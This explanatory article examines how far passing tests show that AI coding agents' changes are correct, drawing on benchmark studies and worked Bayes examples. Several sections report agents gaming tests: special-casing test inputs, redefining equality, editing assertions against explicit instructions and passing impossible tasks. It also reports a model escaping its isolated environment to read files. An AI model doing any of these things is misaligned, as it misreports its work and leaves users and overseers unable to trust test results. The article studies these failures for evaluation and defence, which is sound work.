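The 34.3% doesn't measure how often such failures happen in ordinary work. He and colleagues kept a task only if they had a natural-looking patch that fixed the bug but broke the requirement, so this failure was possible in every task. The bugs were also artificial, and each model tried each task only once.

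### Correct changes that fail

Tests also reject some correct changes. Astropy had an error message that could read "expected 'time'" but found "time", when the real problem was a different missing column. The developers changed the message to list all the required columns, and their test compares the new message word for word. An agent that wrote an equally clear message in its own words would fail, even though the issue didn't give the required wording.

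OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. According to the research group Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, the audit covered 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. These tasks were the most likely to have unfair tests, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Still, at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, had this fault.

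METR found much less false rejection than OpenAI did. The maintainers in its study reviewed 31 patches that had failed the benchmark's tests, covering 27 issues, and would have accepted a patch for only one issue. The two results are compatible because OpenAI counted tests that could reject a correct solution, while METR counted failed patches that a maintainer would accept. Since the maintainers also turned down a third of the human fixes, they may have turned down some patches that worked. One issue in 27 is also consistent with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 19%.

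### From error rates to a probability

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a passing change is correct from three numbers: the share of all changes that are correct, the share of correct changes that pass, and the share of wrong changes that pass.

Suppose that 60% of an agent's changes are correct, that correct changes pass 95% of the time, and that wrong ones pass 30% of the time. Out of 1,000 changes, 600 are correct and 570 of those pass. The other 400 are wrong and 120 of those pass. That makes 690 passing changes, of which 570 are correct:

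```
P(correct | pass) = (0.60 * 0.95) / (0.60 * 0.95 + 0.40 * 0.30)
                  = 0.57 / 0.69
                  = 0.83, or 83%
```

Passing the tests raises the probability that a change is correct from 60% to 83%, so about one passing change in six is still wrong.

How often the agent's changes are correct to begin with matters as much as the tests do. If only 30% are correct, perhaps because the tasks are harder, a pass on the same tests raises the probability that a change is correct to just 58%. If 90% are correct, a pass raises it to 97%. With better tests, which wrong changes pass only 10% of the time, a pass raises the original 60% to 93%.

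False rejection of correct changes makes a pass slightly weaker evidence that a change is correct, but makes a failure much weaker evidence that it is wrong. If correct changes pass only 80% of the time instead of 95%, the probability that a change is correct after a pass drops from 83% to 80%. The probability that it is correct after a failure rises from 10% to 30%. An agent that treats every failure as proof of a fault would spend a lot of effort on changes that break working code.

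### Why a published rate doesn't transfer

The rates that most of the studies report can't be put into this formula. They are the share of passing changes that are wrong (17% in the example), while the formula uses the share of wrong changes that pass (30%).

Yu, Cao and colleagues' results for individual models show how much the two can differ. The table covers four models that worked on SWE-bench Verified through a command line. Its last two columns are calculated from the scores, with a patch counted as correct if it passes the strengthened suite and wrong otherwise.

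| Model | Original score | Strengthened score | Passing patches that are wrong | Wrong patches that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74.4% | 58.0% | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% | 44.6% | 25% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 16.8% | 28% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.0% | 5.6% | 30% | 3% |

All four models' patches were run against the same tests, but a wrong patch by Claude 4.5 Opus was about five times as likely to pass as one by GPT-4o. A weak model's wrong patches are probably often broken in obvious ways, which almost any test will catch. A stronger model tends to get the main case right and miss something less obvious, as the agents did with the numeric password. The share of wrong patches that pass therefore depends on the model as well as the tests, so a team that switches to a better model can't assume its tests will catch the same share of mistakes as before. A patch that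 passes is still slightly more likely to be correct if it comes from a stronger model, because more of that model's patches are correct to begin with.

The share of tasks in which SWE-ABS rejected a previously accepted patch also varied by project. Among projects with at least 20 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, it ranged from 28% for scikit-learn to 82% for astropy. These are all popular, well-maintained Python projects, and the share for a company's private code could easily fall outside that range.

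Benchmark tasks also include at least one test that the developers wrote for that particular fix, which most everyday work lacks. When someone asks an agent for a new feature, the existing tests predate it, so passing them may show that the old features still work but not that the new one does.

A team can estimate what share of its own passing changes are wrong by having someone carefully review a random sample of them. If eight out of 50 turn out to be wrong, the estimate is 16%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 29%. This method doesn't need Bayes' rule, but the estimate holds only for the agent, the tests and the kind of task in the sample.

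## Tests supplied by the user as a source of assurance

Most of those error rates come from benchmarks that hide the scoring tests from the agent. In ordinary work, the user may supply tests with the task, and the agent can usually read them and run them any number of times. This affects the premise that nobody fitted the code or the tests to produce the pass. Tests written before the agent's code can't have been fitted to that code unless the agent edits them, but they can still influence how the agent writes it.

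### What the user's tests add and leave out

Suppose the owner of the upload site asks an agent to write `upload_fee` and supplies three tests:

```python
def test_guest_large():
    assert upload_fee(200, False) == 5

def test_member_large():
    assert upload_fee(200, True) == 3

def test_guest_small():
    assert upload_fee(50, False) == 0
```

Tests supplied by the user can expose an agent's misreading of the requirements because the agent didn't write them. When the agent took "owners and administrators may delete a file" to mean that a person must be both, the tests it wrote contained the same mistake. A test from the site's owner, checking that a file's owner can delete it without being an administrator, would have failed.

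User-supplied tests also record exactly part of what the user wants. The second test, for example, specifies the amount of the discount, which a request for "a discount for members" leaves out. The user also set the expected values before the work started, so nobody could have copied them from the new code's output.

But the tests cover only what the owner thought of. The first version of `upload_fee` passes all three and still gives a member with a 50 MB file a fee of −2. The tests also omit requirements that seem too obvious to write down, such as that calculating a fee shouldn't take ten seconds. And if the owner typed 4 instead of 3 in the second test, a correct function would fail, and an agent that trusted the test would build the wrong discount.

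When a change passes the user's own tests and later turns out to be faulty, people may attribute the fault to a gap in the tests and hold the user responsible. That can be a fair way to decide who pays for the repair, but it doesn't make the tests more complete. A user who supplies the tests takes on the job of thinking of every case that matters, perhaps without realising it, and a pass doesn't show whether anyone has done that.

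The user is responsible for the size of the discount, because only the user knows what it should be. That reasoning is less convincing for the negative fee, which arises because the code subtracts the discount even when there is no fee to reduce. The agent is better placed to notice this than an owner who never reads the code.

### How much visible tests help

Test-driven development means writing the tests first and then writing code until they pass. Evidence suggests that it helps agents, but the measured gains are small.

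In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) used 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In one experiment, they showed models the benchmark's held-out tests and let them revise their patches. The number of tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved rose from 229 to 243, about three percentage points. The size of this gain is uncertain because the paper's table for the experiment lists only 210 resolved tasks and the text doesn't explain the difference. Among the patches that passed the revealed tests, 5.8% of Claude's and 11.3% of GPT-4o's failed regression tests.

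Both models are old, and they revised a single starting patch in a fixed loop, so a current agent might gain more. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) also found that agents solved fewer ordinary SWE-bench tasks when they couldn't see the tests. Letting agents submit several times, with feedback on which tests had failed, raised the average pass rate from 80% to 83%.

The much larger improvement with TiCoder, the tool that asks users to confirm proposed tests, was in how well developers judged code. That supports writing tests as a way for people to work out what they want, but it doesn't show that agents write better code when given the tests.

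### When the tests become a target

An agent that can run the tests usually stops at the first version that passes, even if that version has a fault the tests miss.

In the earlier Bayes example, 60% of changes were correct, correct ones passed 95% of the time and wrong ones 30% of the time, so a pass supported an 83% probability that the change was correct. Suppose that repeated attempts raise the pass rate of wrong changes to 90%:

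```
P(correct | pass) = (0.60 * 0.95) / (0.60 * 0.95 + 0.40 * 0.90)
                  = 0.57 / 0.93
                  = 0.61, or 61%
```

The probability was 60% before anyone ran a test, so the pass barely raises it. If an agent kept replacing each failed wrong version with another wrong version, and each had an independent 30% chance of passing, seven attempts would be enough to push the chance of a wrong version passing above 90%, to 92%.

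Agents also rerun tests to repair their code, which corrects some changes that were wrong at first and raises the share of correct changes above 60%. If repair raised that share to 80%, then 81% of passing changes would be correct, close to the original 83%. Out of 1,000 changes, 760 correct ones would pass instead of 570, but 180 wrong ones would pass instead of 120. For 83% of passing changes to be correct again, repair would have to raise the overall share of correct changes to about 82%.

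Repair and fitting both raise the pass rate on the visible tests, so that rate can't show which effect is larger. To separate them, one can save the agent's first and last versions and run both on tests the agent never had access to. A rise in the share that pass those hidden tests is evidence of repair. If a growing share of the versions that fail the hidden tests pass the visible ones, that is evidence of fitting.

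Another of Ahmed and colleagues' experiments comes close to this. A model wrote a patch for each task, and a separate system using the same model wrote a test from the issue and the old code. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 of the 449 patches passed their test on the first try, but 50 of those (21.8%) failed the project's own tests. For the other 220, the model saw the test and the error output and could revise the patch or the test for up to 15 rounds. This produced 22 more passes, but 14 of them failed the developers' hidden tests.

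One of the other eight patches had been correct from the start, and the loop broke two other patches that had been correct, so the net gain was five correct patches. The loop added almost three times as many wrong patches that passed. The share of passing patches that were wrong rose from 21.8% to 25.5%. This change was much smaller than in the Bayes example because the loop rarely turned a failure into a pass.

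A model wrote these tests, and a wrong patch might be less likely to pass a careful user's tests. The tasks that reached the loop were also probably harder than the rest, so they would likely have had more mistakes anyway. But those wrong patches failed their tests before the loop, which would have warned the user, and passed them afterwards.

More attempts also give an agent more chances to find a shortcut. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) placed models in text games that contained a deliberate loophole. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often needed several games to find it, but after using it once, they almost always used it again. Two other models never used it in this setting. A long coding session similarly lets an agent build on whatever worked earlier, although games differ from software projects.

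### Ways of fitting code to tests

The simplest form of fitting is special-casing, which means writing code for the particular inputs in the tests. This function passes all three of the owner's tests:

```python
def upload_fee(size_mb, is_member):
    if size_mb == 200 and is_member:
        return 3
    if size_mb == 200:
        return 5
    return 0
```

A guest with a 201 MB file pays nothing. Anyone who reads a function this short can see the problem, but it can go unnoticed in a larger program. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a supposed compiler of 2,900 lines that stored the test inputs in a table.

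Code can also satisfy an assertion without having the behaviour that the assertion is meant to check, like the patch that flushed Django's output on every write. Zhong and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a Django test required an error code to equal two different strings. GPT-5 wrapped the error code in an object that counted as equal to any string, so both assertions passed.

In another case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote code that counted calls to a function and returned a different database name on the second call, because the test expected two different results for the same input.

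The agent can also change the tests by deleting one, marking it to be skipped, or altering the expected value. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed an assertion in a scikit-learn test, although it had been instructed in capitals not to modify the tests. It left a comment correctly explaining that the original assertion contradicted how Python classes work. The researchers had made that test wrong on purpose, and the model had been instructed to stop and report such a test.

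Fitting doesn't require an intention to deceive. One Django issue in Ahmed and colleagues' study was a request for the administration page to display stored data in JSON, a common text format, instead of Python's own notation. The visible test used one small example. After revision, the model's patch converted the data to JSON and displayed the placeholder for an empty value whenever the conversion failed. The hidden tests included data that JSON can't represent, which Django was supposed to show in Python's notation. The revised patch would have shown administrators a blank in place of that data, a mistake that a programmer in a hurry could also have made.

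Researchers use the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" for cases where a system scores well on a measure without achieving what the measure is meant to represent. A test pass obtained this way is equally weak evidence whether or not the agent intended to game the test, although both terms suggest that it did.

### How often agents do it

ImpossibleBench measures fitting with tests that contradict the task description, so any pass means that the agent departed from the description. Zhong and colleagues made two versions of each task they took from SWE-bench Verified. In one, they changed a single expected value in the tests, and in the other, they kept the original assertion and added one that contradicted it. They removed altered tests that the developers' fix or the unchanged code could pass, which left 349 tasks in each version.

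The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. They had instructions to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, and not to shape the code to pass it. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the tasks with one altered test value. On tasks with contradictory assertions, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%, and o3 passed 49%.

The 76% needs careful interpretation, because an agent that finds a description and a test in conflict could reasonably suppose that the test is a more exact record of what the user wants. In one task, Django was supposed to prefer new option names to outdated ones, but the altered test expected the outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 followed the test and defended this as backward compatibility, and a second model checking for cheating accepted the explanation. This defence is weaker for the contradictory tasks, because no sensible behaviour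 satisfies both assertions.

Neither figure estimates how often agents fit code to the tests in everyday work, where they can usually pass legitimately. But agents do encounter incorrect tests in that work, and OpenAI's audit found many even in a benchmark that developers had screened.

Most of the available rates for models released in 2026 are for Anthropic's models, and these come from secondary accounts of the company's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary, gives results for Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 on coding problems that have no honest solution. The technology site All Things How gives results for Opus 4.7 on these problems, and its figures for Opus 4.6 match those in *Reward Hacking*.

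| Model | Ordinary instructions | Instructions that discourage cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

All these rates are multiples of 2.5 percentage points, which is consistent with as few as 40 attempts, so small differences between models may be chance. The rates also can't be compared directly with those from ImpossibleBench, which may have used different tasks and instructions.

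Evidence on the newest models is thinner. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, says the model is less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task, but gives no rates. The security company Endor Labs ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on tasks drawn from past security fixes, checked for cheating, and found nothing to remove from the score. However, each task ran only once, and unlike those in ImpossibleBench, the tasks were not designed to make honest success impossible.

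Training may be part of the cause. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that every frontier model it tested exploited flaws in its tasks. Grok 4 did so most often and Claude models least often. The paper also found that reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewards a model for reaching successful results, substantially increased how often models did this.

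Instructions can greatly affect how often a model passes flawed tests, at least on small problems. Zhong and colleagues also altered the tests of 103 programming puzzles. With contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 92% of the puzzles under loose instructions, but only 1% when told to stop if a test was flawed and not to fit its code to that test. Under the same strict instructions, o3 still passed 33%. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, stricter instructions lowered GPT-5's pass rate only from 66% to 54%.

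Letting the agent give up worked better there. When agents could end the task by asking for a human, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. A user who writes "make these tests pass" and offers no alternative leaves the agent no honest way to respond to a wrong test.

### Comparing visible and held-out results

SpecBench tests whether code that passes visible tests also does what the rest of the specification requires. In its 30 tasks, agents build whole programs, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. Each task has a written specification, a visible suite that tests features one at a time, and a held-out suite that tests the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, and a held-out test combines all three in one query. A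 reference program passes both suites, so it is possible to satisfy both.

Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on held-out tests. Visible scores were close to 100% for nearly every combination of model and method, but held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code's gap was between 43 and 48 percentage points with each of three methods for organising its repeated attempts.

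The gap was larger for larger programs. On tasks whose reference program had under 10,000 lines, the worst gap was 21 points. Above 25,000 lines it reached 100, meaning that a program passed every visible test and no held-out test. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in size. But program size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap.

More attempts didn't reliably close the gap. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search, and the worst gaps often grew. Keeping the best version so far sometimes helped, but it sometimes preserved a version that did well only on the visible tests.

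The measurement does not show that the whole "reward hacking gap" comes from reward hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026), another study of reward hacking, warns that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is not by itself evidence of reward hacking. Combining features is harder than implementing them separately, so an agent that had never seen the visible tests might still do better on them than on the held-out suite. The gap was also larger for weaker models, as one would expect if much of it came from lack of skill. To isolate the effect of fitting code to the visible tests, Zhao and colleagues would need to compare agents that could see those tests with agents that could not.

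Whatever the cause of the gap, a user who supplied only the visible tests would have seen almost perfect test results from programs that often failed when people used two features together.

### Held-out tests, read-only tests and fresh tests

A user can withhold some of the tests and run them only on the finished change. The agent then can't use them to choose between versions, so its repeated attempts don't weaken a pass on them as evidence. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests reduced the pass rate on impossible tasks to nearly zero, but it also lowered scores on ordinary tasks because the agents lost useful information. Withholding only part of the suite is a compromise, since the agent can still learn the main requirements from the visible tests.

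Held-out tests lose their value if the agent can learn from them. Fawcett found that agents could rerun a withheld test and read the expected answer in its failure message. Adding the missing information to the specification removed the need for this, but the agents still ran the withheld suite two to five times. A pass-or-fail result alone reveals less, but it is still feedback. When Ahmed and colleagues hid the test from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and told it only whether the patch had passed, 13 of the 18 newly passing patches were wrong, compared with 14 of 22 when it could read the test. The samples are too small to show that one condition was worse than the other, but hiding the test's text clearly didn't solve the problem.

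An agent may also pass tests by finding a known fix. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, compared ordinary benchmark runs with runs under a stricter harness and attributes part of the ordinary scores to access to such fixes. Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate fell from 91.2% to 82.0% under the stricter harness. A copied fix may be correct, so copying matters more for judging the model's skill than for judging that particular change. Isolation can also fail: Anthropic reports that during outside testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a weakness in its isolated environment to read files outside it. An agent that did this could read a held-out test stored on the same machine.

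Making the test files read-only lets the agent see the expected values but not change them. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests lowered scores on ordinary tasks, and read-only access restored them. Read-only access was particularly effective against Claude Opus 4.1, since Claude models did more than 79% of their cheating on the contradictory tasks by editing tests. It did not stop special-casing or redefined equality, since neither requires editing the test files. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four forms of cheating in more than 14% of their cases, so it blocked only some of their methods.

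File permissions in the agent's workspace may not protect the user's tests, because the agent may be able to change the permissions or the settings that decide which tests run. It is safer to let the agent edit its copy freely and then run the user's original tests with the original settings on the submitted code in a clean environment, as SWE-bench does. The user can then be more confident that the tests that passed are the ones they wrote, but the code may still fit those tests too closely.

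Fresh tests, written or generated after the agent submits, address that remaining problem. In the Bayes example, repeated attempts left a pass supporting only 61%. Suppose the user then runs new tests that correct changes pass 95% of the time and wrong ones 30% of the time:

```
P(correct | both pass) = (0.57 * 0.95) / (0.57 * 0.95 + 0.36 * 0.30)
                       = 0.83, or 83%
```

The new tests bring the probability back to 83%. That figure is somewhat high, because wrong changes that passed the first suite may have less obvious faults and so pass the second more easily. If the new tests resemble the old ones, for example by checking the fee on another 200 MB file, they will add very little assurance.

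Property-based tests make it easy to generate new inputs. For `upload_fee`, the owner could draw a thousand new file sizes after submission and check that guests pay 5 for every file above 100 MB and nothing for any other file. The special-cased function would fail on almost every large file. But if the owner sends those failures back to the agent, the agent can fit its code to that sample too, so the next submission needs a new one.

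## Tests written by the agent itself

When nobody supplies tests, the agent usually writes them along with the code. Even if the agent takes no shortcuts, this can break the assumption that nobody fitted the code or the tests to produce the pass, because both come from the same reading of the request. If that reading is wrong, the tests contain the same mistake as the code and pass anyway. This is a common-cause error, in which one cause defeats two safeguards meant to be separate.

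### One misreading in both places

The agent was asked for a function that returns an uploaded file by name, and it wrote `get_upload`. It assumed that the site keeps each file in the uploads folder under the name its owner gave it. Suppose the site instead saves every upload under a number, such as 4817, and keeps the names in a database. Then `get_upload("report.pdf")` finds nothing on the live site and returns `None`, as does a call with any other file's name.

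The three tests still pass, because their set-up step puts files called report.pdf and photo.jpg in the folder. The agent based this set-up on the same assumption as the code. The expected values are correct, since a request for report.pdf should return its contents. More tests with the same set-up would also pass, however many there were. A test that first saved a file through the site's upload page would fail.

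Tests catch fewer misread requests when their author makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose an agent misreads one request in ten and makes no other mistakes. If it writes each misreading into both the code and the tests, every change passes and 10% of passing changes are wrong, the same share as without tests. Now suppose another author writes the tests and also misreads one request in ten, independently of the agent. Both read the request correctly 81% of the time and make the same mistake at most 1% of the time, so at most about 1.2% of passing changes are wrong. If the second author instead repeats half of the agent's misreadings, that share is 5.6%.

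Mistakes can also pass from the code to the tests. *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024) found that models that had seen incorrect code were more likely to write tests that passed on that code. Tests detected 13.5% of bugs from real projects when written with the correct code in view, and 7.1% when written with incorrect code in view. The models were misled less by their own code than by other code, but these models are now old. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) found that tests generated after faulty code had a fault detection rate of 14%, significantly lower than tests generated independently.

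Writing the tests first prevents the agent from copying the code's mistakes into them. It doesn't help with `get_upload`, because the agent misunderstood file names before it wrote anything.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Engineers had to consider whether different authors make different mistakes long before there were coding agents. Some proposed differential testing for safety-critical software, which meant comparing the outputs of two separately written versions and assuming the output was right whenever they agreed. This is reliable only if the two versions rarely contain the same mistake.

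*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption with the 27 programs mentioned earlier. Students at two universities worked separately from the same specification, each writing a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran it on a million inputs and compared its results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

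Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, shared failures would have occurred on about 126 inputs.

One shared fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points. If the points are in line, the angle is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson attribute this to a poor understanding of geometry rather than to an unclear specification, so a better specification might not have prevented it.

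Knight and Leveson warned that the result of their experiment might not extend to other programs. Some supporters of multi-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had made inaccurate statements about their work.

### Two models, or two runs of one model

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the same specification, using 23 models in five coding agents and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 screening tests, and 27 of those never failed on the million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Most of the expected 115 come from one program that failed 10,469 times. The Rust programs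 had 419 shared failures, compared with about five expected.

The main cause was again geometry. The program has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle can contain them, so these versions sometimes reported that the points didn't fit when they did.

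Using different agents didn't reduce shared failures much. Among pairs of programs that each failed at least once, 55% of pairs from different agents failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65% of pairs from the same agent.

These experiments compared programs with each other, but a program and its tests can share mistakes in the same way. A test writer has to solve the same geometry problem to work out the expected result for three points, and may well choose the same wrong circle. The writer is less likely to repeat the mistake on an easy case worked out by hand, but such a case is also less likely to expose the mistake in the program.

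Neither experiment measured how often two runs of one model make the same mistake, because Ron and colleagues ran each configuration only once. Two runs probably have more in common than two models do, since they share all of their training. A second run can still catch a slip, such as a mistyped variable, that it probably won't repeat.

The voting results fit this distinction between slips and shared misconceptions. When Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. The other two programs in a group could outvote the one that had failed 10,469 times. But if two programs in a group used the wrong circle, the vote was still wrong, and the worst groups failed on 419 inputs.

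### Failing on the old code and passing on the new

For a bug fix, the agent can require its new test to be fail-to-pass, meaning that it fails before the fix and passes after it. This excludes tests that give the same result with or without the fix. Xu and Wu found that such tests are common.

But the requirement is weak, because a test can meet it by detecting any difference between the two versions. Suppose the site's owner reports that members get a fee of −2 for small files. An agent changes `upload_fee` to charge members 3 for every file and writes this test:

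```python
def test_small_member():
    assert upload_fee(50, True) >= 0
```

The test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, although the member should pay nothing. A test can also meet the requirement but be too strict. If the agent correctly fixed the fee by adding a helper function and its test called that function by name, the test would reject every correct fix without a function of that name.

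Guan, Fu and colleagues (2026) call the requirement easily exploited. Their benchmark, *SWE-Cycle*, includes writing tests, and they also have a model judge whether the assertions are accurate and the tests cover the important cases.

### How well agents' tests judge patches

*SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) measured how well agents' tests distinguish correct patches from wrong ones. Its benchmark has 619 tasks in ten programming languages and 82,579 patches by 23 models. It counts the 27,749 patches that passed their task's official tests as correct and the other 54,830 as wrong.

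For each task, an agent writes a set of tests. The benchmark runs those tests on the old code, on the reference patch and on every other patch for the task, and reports four main measures:

- **Reference recognition** is the share of tasks on which the tests fail on the old code and pass with the reference patch.
- **Wrong-patch detection** is the share of wrong patches that the tests reject, averaged over the tasks.
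- **Correct-patch acceptance** is the share of correct patches that the tests accept, averaged in the same way.
- **Joint validation** is the share of tasks on which the tests recognise the reference patch, reject every wrong patch and accept every correct one.

These are the results for the four models with the highest joint scores in the paper's main table:

| Model | Reference recognition | Wrong-patch detection | Correct-patch acceptance | Joint validation |
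|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.29% | 88.57% | 50.20% | 9.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.11% | 83.74% | 62.19% | 7.92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.17% | 85.91% | 66.76% | 7.11% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.12% | 80.24% | 40.64% | 5.98% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over the two Claude models in joint validation is not statistically significant. The joint scores are low partly because a task has 133 patches on average and one wrong verdict fails the whole task. Someone who wants to judge a single patch needs the detection and acceptance rates instead.

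In the earlier Bayes example, 60% of changes were correct. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests accept 50.2% of correct patches and at most 11.4% of wrong ones, so a pass would raise the probability that a patch is correct from 60% to about 87%. A failure would lower it only to about 46%, because the tests accept only about half of the correct patches.

The 87% is probably too high for an agent that tests its own patch. Most of the patches in the benchmark came from other models, whose mistakes may differ from those of the agent that wrote the tests. An agent's own wrong patch is more likely to reflect the same misreading of the task as its tests. But Lu and colleagues removed tasks on which a range of agents consistently recognised the reference patch, so agents may write better tests for ordinary tasks.

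In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote tests for a bug in Caddy, a web server that failed to start if its `default_bind` setting listed more than one network address to use. The tests failed on the old code and passed with the reference patch. However, they did not check the order of the addresses, as the official tests do, so they accepted a patch that counts as wrong. They also required an error message when the list was empty, so they rejected a patch that counts as correct. Across all the patches for this task, they rejected 66.2% of the wrong ones and accepted 49.1% of the correct ones.

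The bug report mentions neither the order of the addresses nor an empty list. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests are wrong about these patches only if the official tests are right, and this dependence on the official tests is the benchmark's main limit. Lu and colleagues used a model's audit and a manual review to remove tasks whose official tests were weak or overly specific. That should help, but official tests can still accept wrong patches and reject right ones, so some of the errors counted against the agents may be correct judgements.

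### Over-mocked tests

A mock is a stand-in that a test uses in place of a real component. Mocks are useful when the real component would be slow or would do something irreversible, such as charging a credit card. This test replaces both of the file operations in `get_upload`:

```python
@patch("uploads.os.path.exists", lambda path: True)
@patch("uploads.open", mock_open(read_data=b"report text"))
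def test_report():
    assert get_upload("report.pdf") == b"report text"
```

The first line makes every file appear to exist, and the second makes every file contain "report text". If the agent forgot the slash between the folder and the file name, every real download would fail, but this test would still pass. It would also pass on the site that saves its files under numbers. A mock contains its author's assumptions about the component it replaces, so if the agent misunderstands that component, the code and the mock are wrong in the same way.

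*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that coding agents were more likely than other contributors to modify tests and to add mocks. It suggests that tests with mocks may be easier to generate automatically but less effective at checking real interactions, and it recommends including guidance on mocks in a project's instructions for agents. The extra mocks alone are not evidence that the tests miss faults, since some may replace components a test should avoid. For `get_upload`, though, a temporary folder with real files would be almost as fast as a mock and would catch the missing slash.

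### Separate verifier agents

A second agent can write the tests without seeing the first agent's conversation or reasoning. *Who Verifies the Builder?* compared this with self-testing on three small services. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service from a specification and wrote its own tests. Another instance of the same model then wrote tests from the specification alone. The researchers froze those tests, and the second instance then read the code and added more.

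The researchers planted 46 faults. Over five runs, the builder's tests detected an average of 85.1% of them and the verifier's tests detected 95.4%. The verifier's tests did better on 11 faults, the builder's did better on one, and the two did equally well on the other 34. In one service, a payment request carried a key so that sending it twice wouldn't charge the user twice. The key had to belong to the user rather than to one login session. The builder implemented this correctly but never tested it, so its tests missed the planted fault that tied the key to the session.

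A fresh context helped the verifier fill gaps in the builder's tests. These results don't show whether it also prevents common-cause errors, because the builder's programs were correct in all 15 runs and there was no misreading for the verifier to share. The verifier also did extra work, including writing tests for mutants that its first tests had missed, so part of the gain may come from that work rather than from the fresh context.

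A verifier based on a different model, GPT-5.5, detected 85.1% of the faults, the same share as the builder's own tests. The comparison covered only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may have been worse at the task.

The extra tests also caused false alarms. Only 0.7% of the Claude verifier's tests checked for the wrong behavior, but one such test is enough to block a release. Even after the researchers corrected for the fault in their harness, the verifier's tests would have blocked a correct program in eight of the 15 runs. But the verifier also raised questions that the specification left open. One was whether an empty payment key is valid, which the builder never raised in its own testing.

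*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* measured the effect of reviewing agents' finished work. Seven coding models attempted tasks from SWE-bench Verified and from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Before the harness accepted a result, a cheaper model, Qwen3.7-Plus, checked it in a fresh context and returned its findings so that problems could be fixed. This raised the average share of solved tasks by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on Terminal-Bench and by 3.9 to 6.6 on SWE-bench, depending on the reviewer's instructions and the information available to it. Costs rose by no more than 25%.

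Having the coding agent recheck its own work achieved at most 6.0 and 6.2 points, and the version that reached those figures cost about one and a half times as much as no check. Independent review was therefore better value, although it was only very slightly more accurate on SWE-bench.

In one task, MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a pattern for finding dates in log entries that contain an IP address. The pattern passed the agent's own tests, but it missed the date when the reviewer tried an entry with the date before the address. The agent had assumed that the address always came first, and it corrected the pattern once it saw the failure.

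The study used only 31 Terminal-Bench tasks and a similarly small number from SWE-bench. Its results also don't clearly support choosing a reviewer from another developer. Averaged over the four forms of review, the two Qwen coding models gained more from the Qwen reviewer than the other five models did on Terminal-Bench, but they gained less than average on SWE-bench.

It probably matters more that the verifier uses a source of information that the builder didn't. For the download function, a verifier that read only the agent's code and tests could easily accept the assumption about file names. A verifier that saved a file through the upload page would discover the numbers, even if it ran on the same model.

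### What an agent's own tests are good for

An agent can write a test that reproduces a reported fault. If the test fails on the old code with the error the user described, that is good evidence that the agent has found the right problem. This evidence comes from the user's report and the old code, so it doesn't depend on whether the agent's fix is correct.

Once someone has confirmed the fix, the test can also catch the fault if it returns. It then matters less that the same agent wrote both the test and the fix, because the test is used to check later changes. But if the expected value is wrong, the test will fail when someone corrects the code, as the tests for `may_delete` would.

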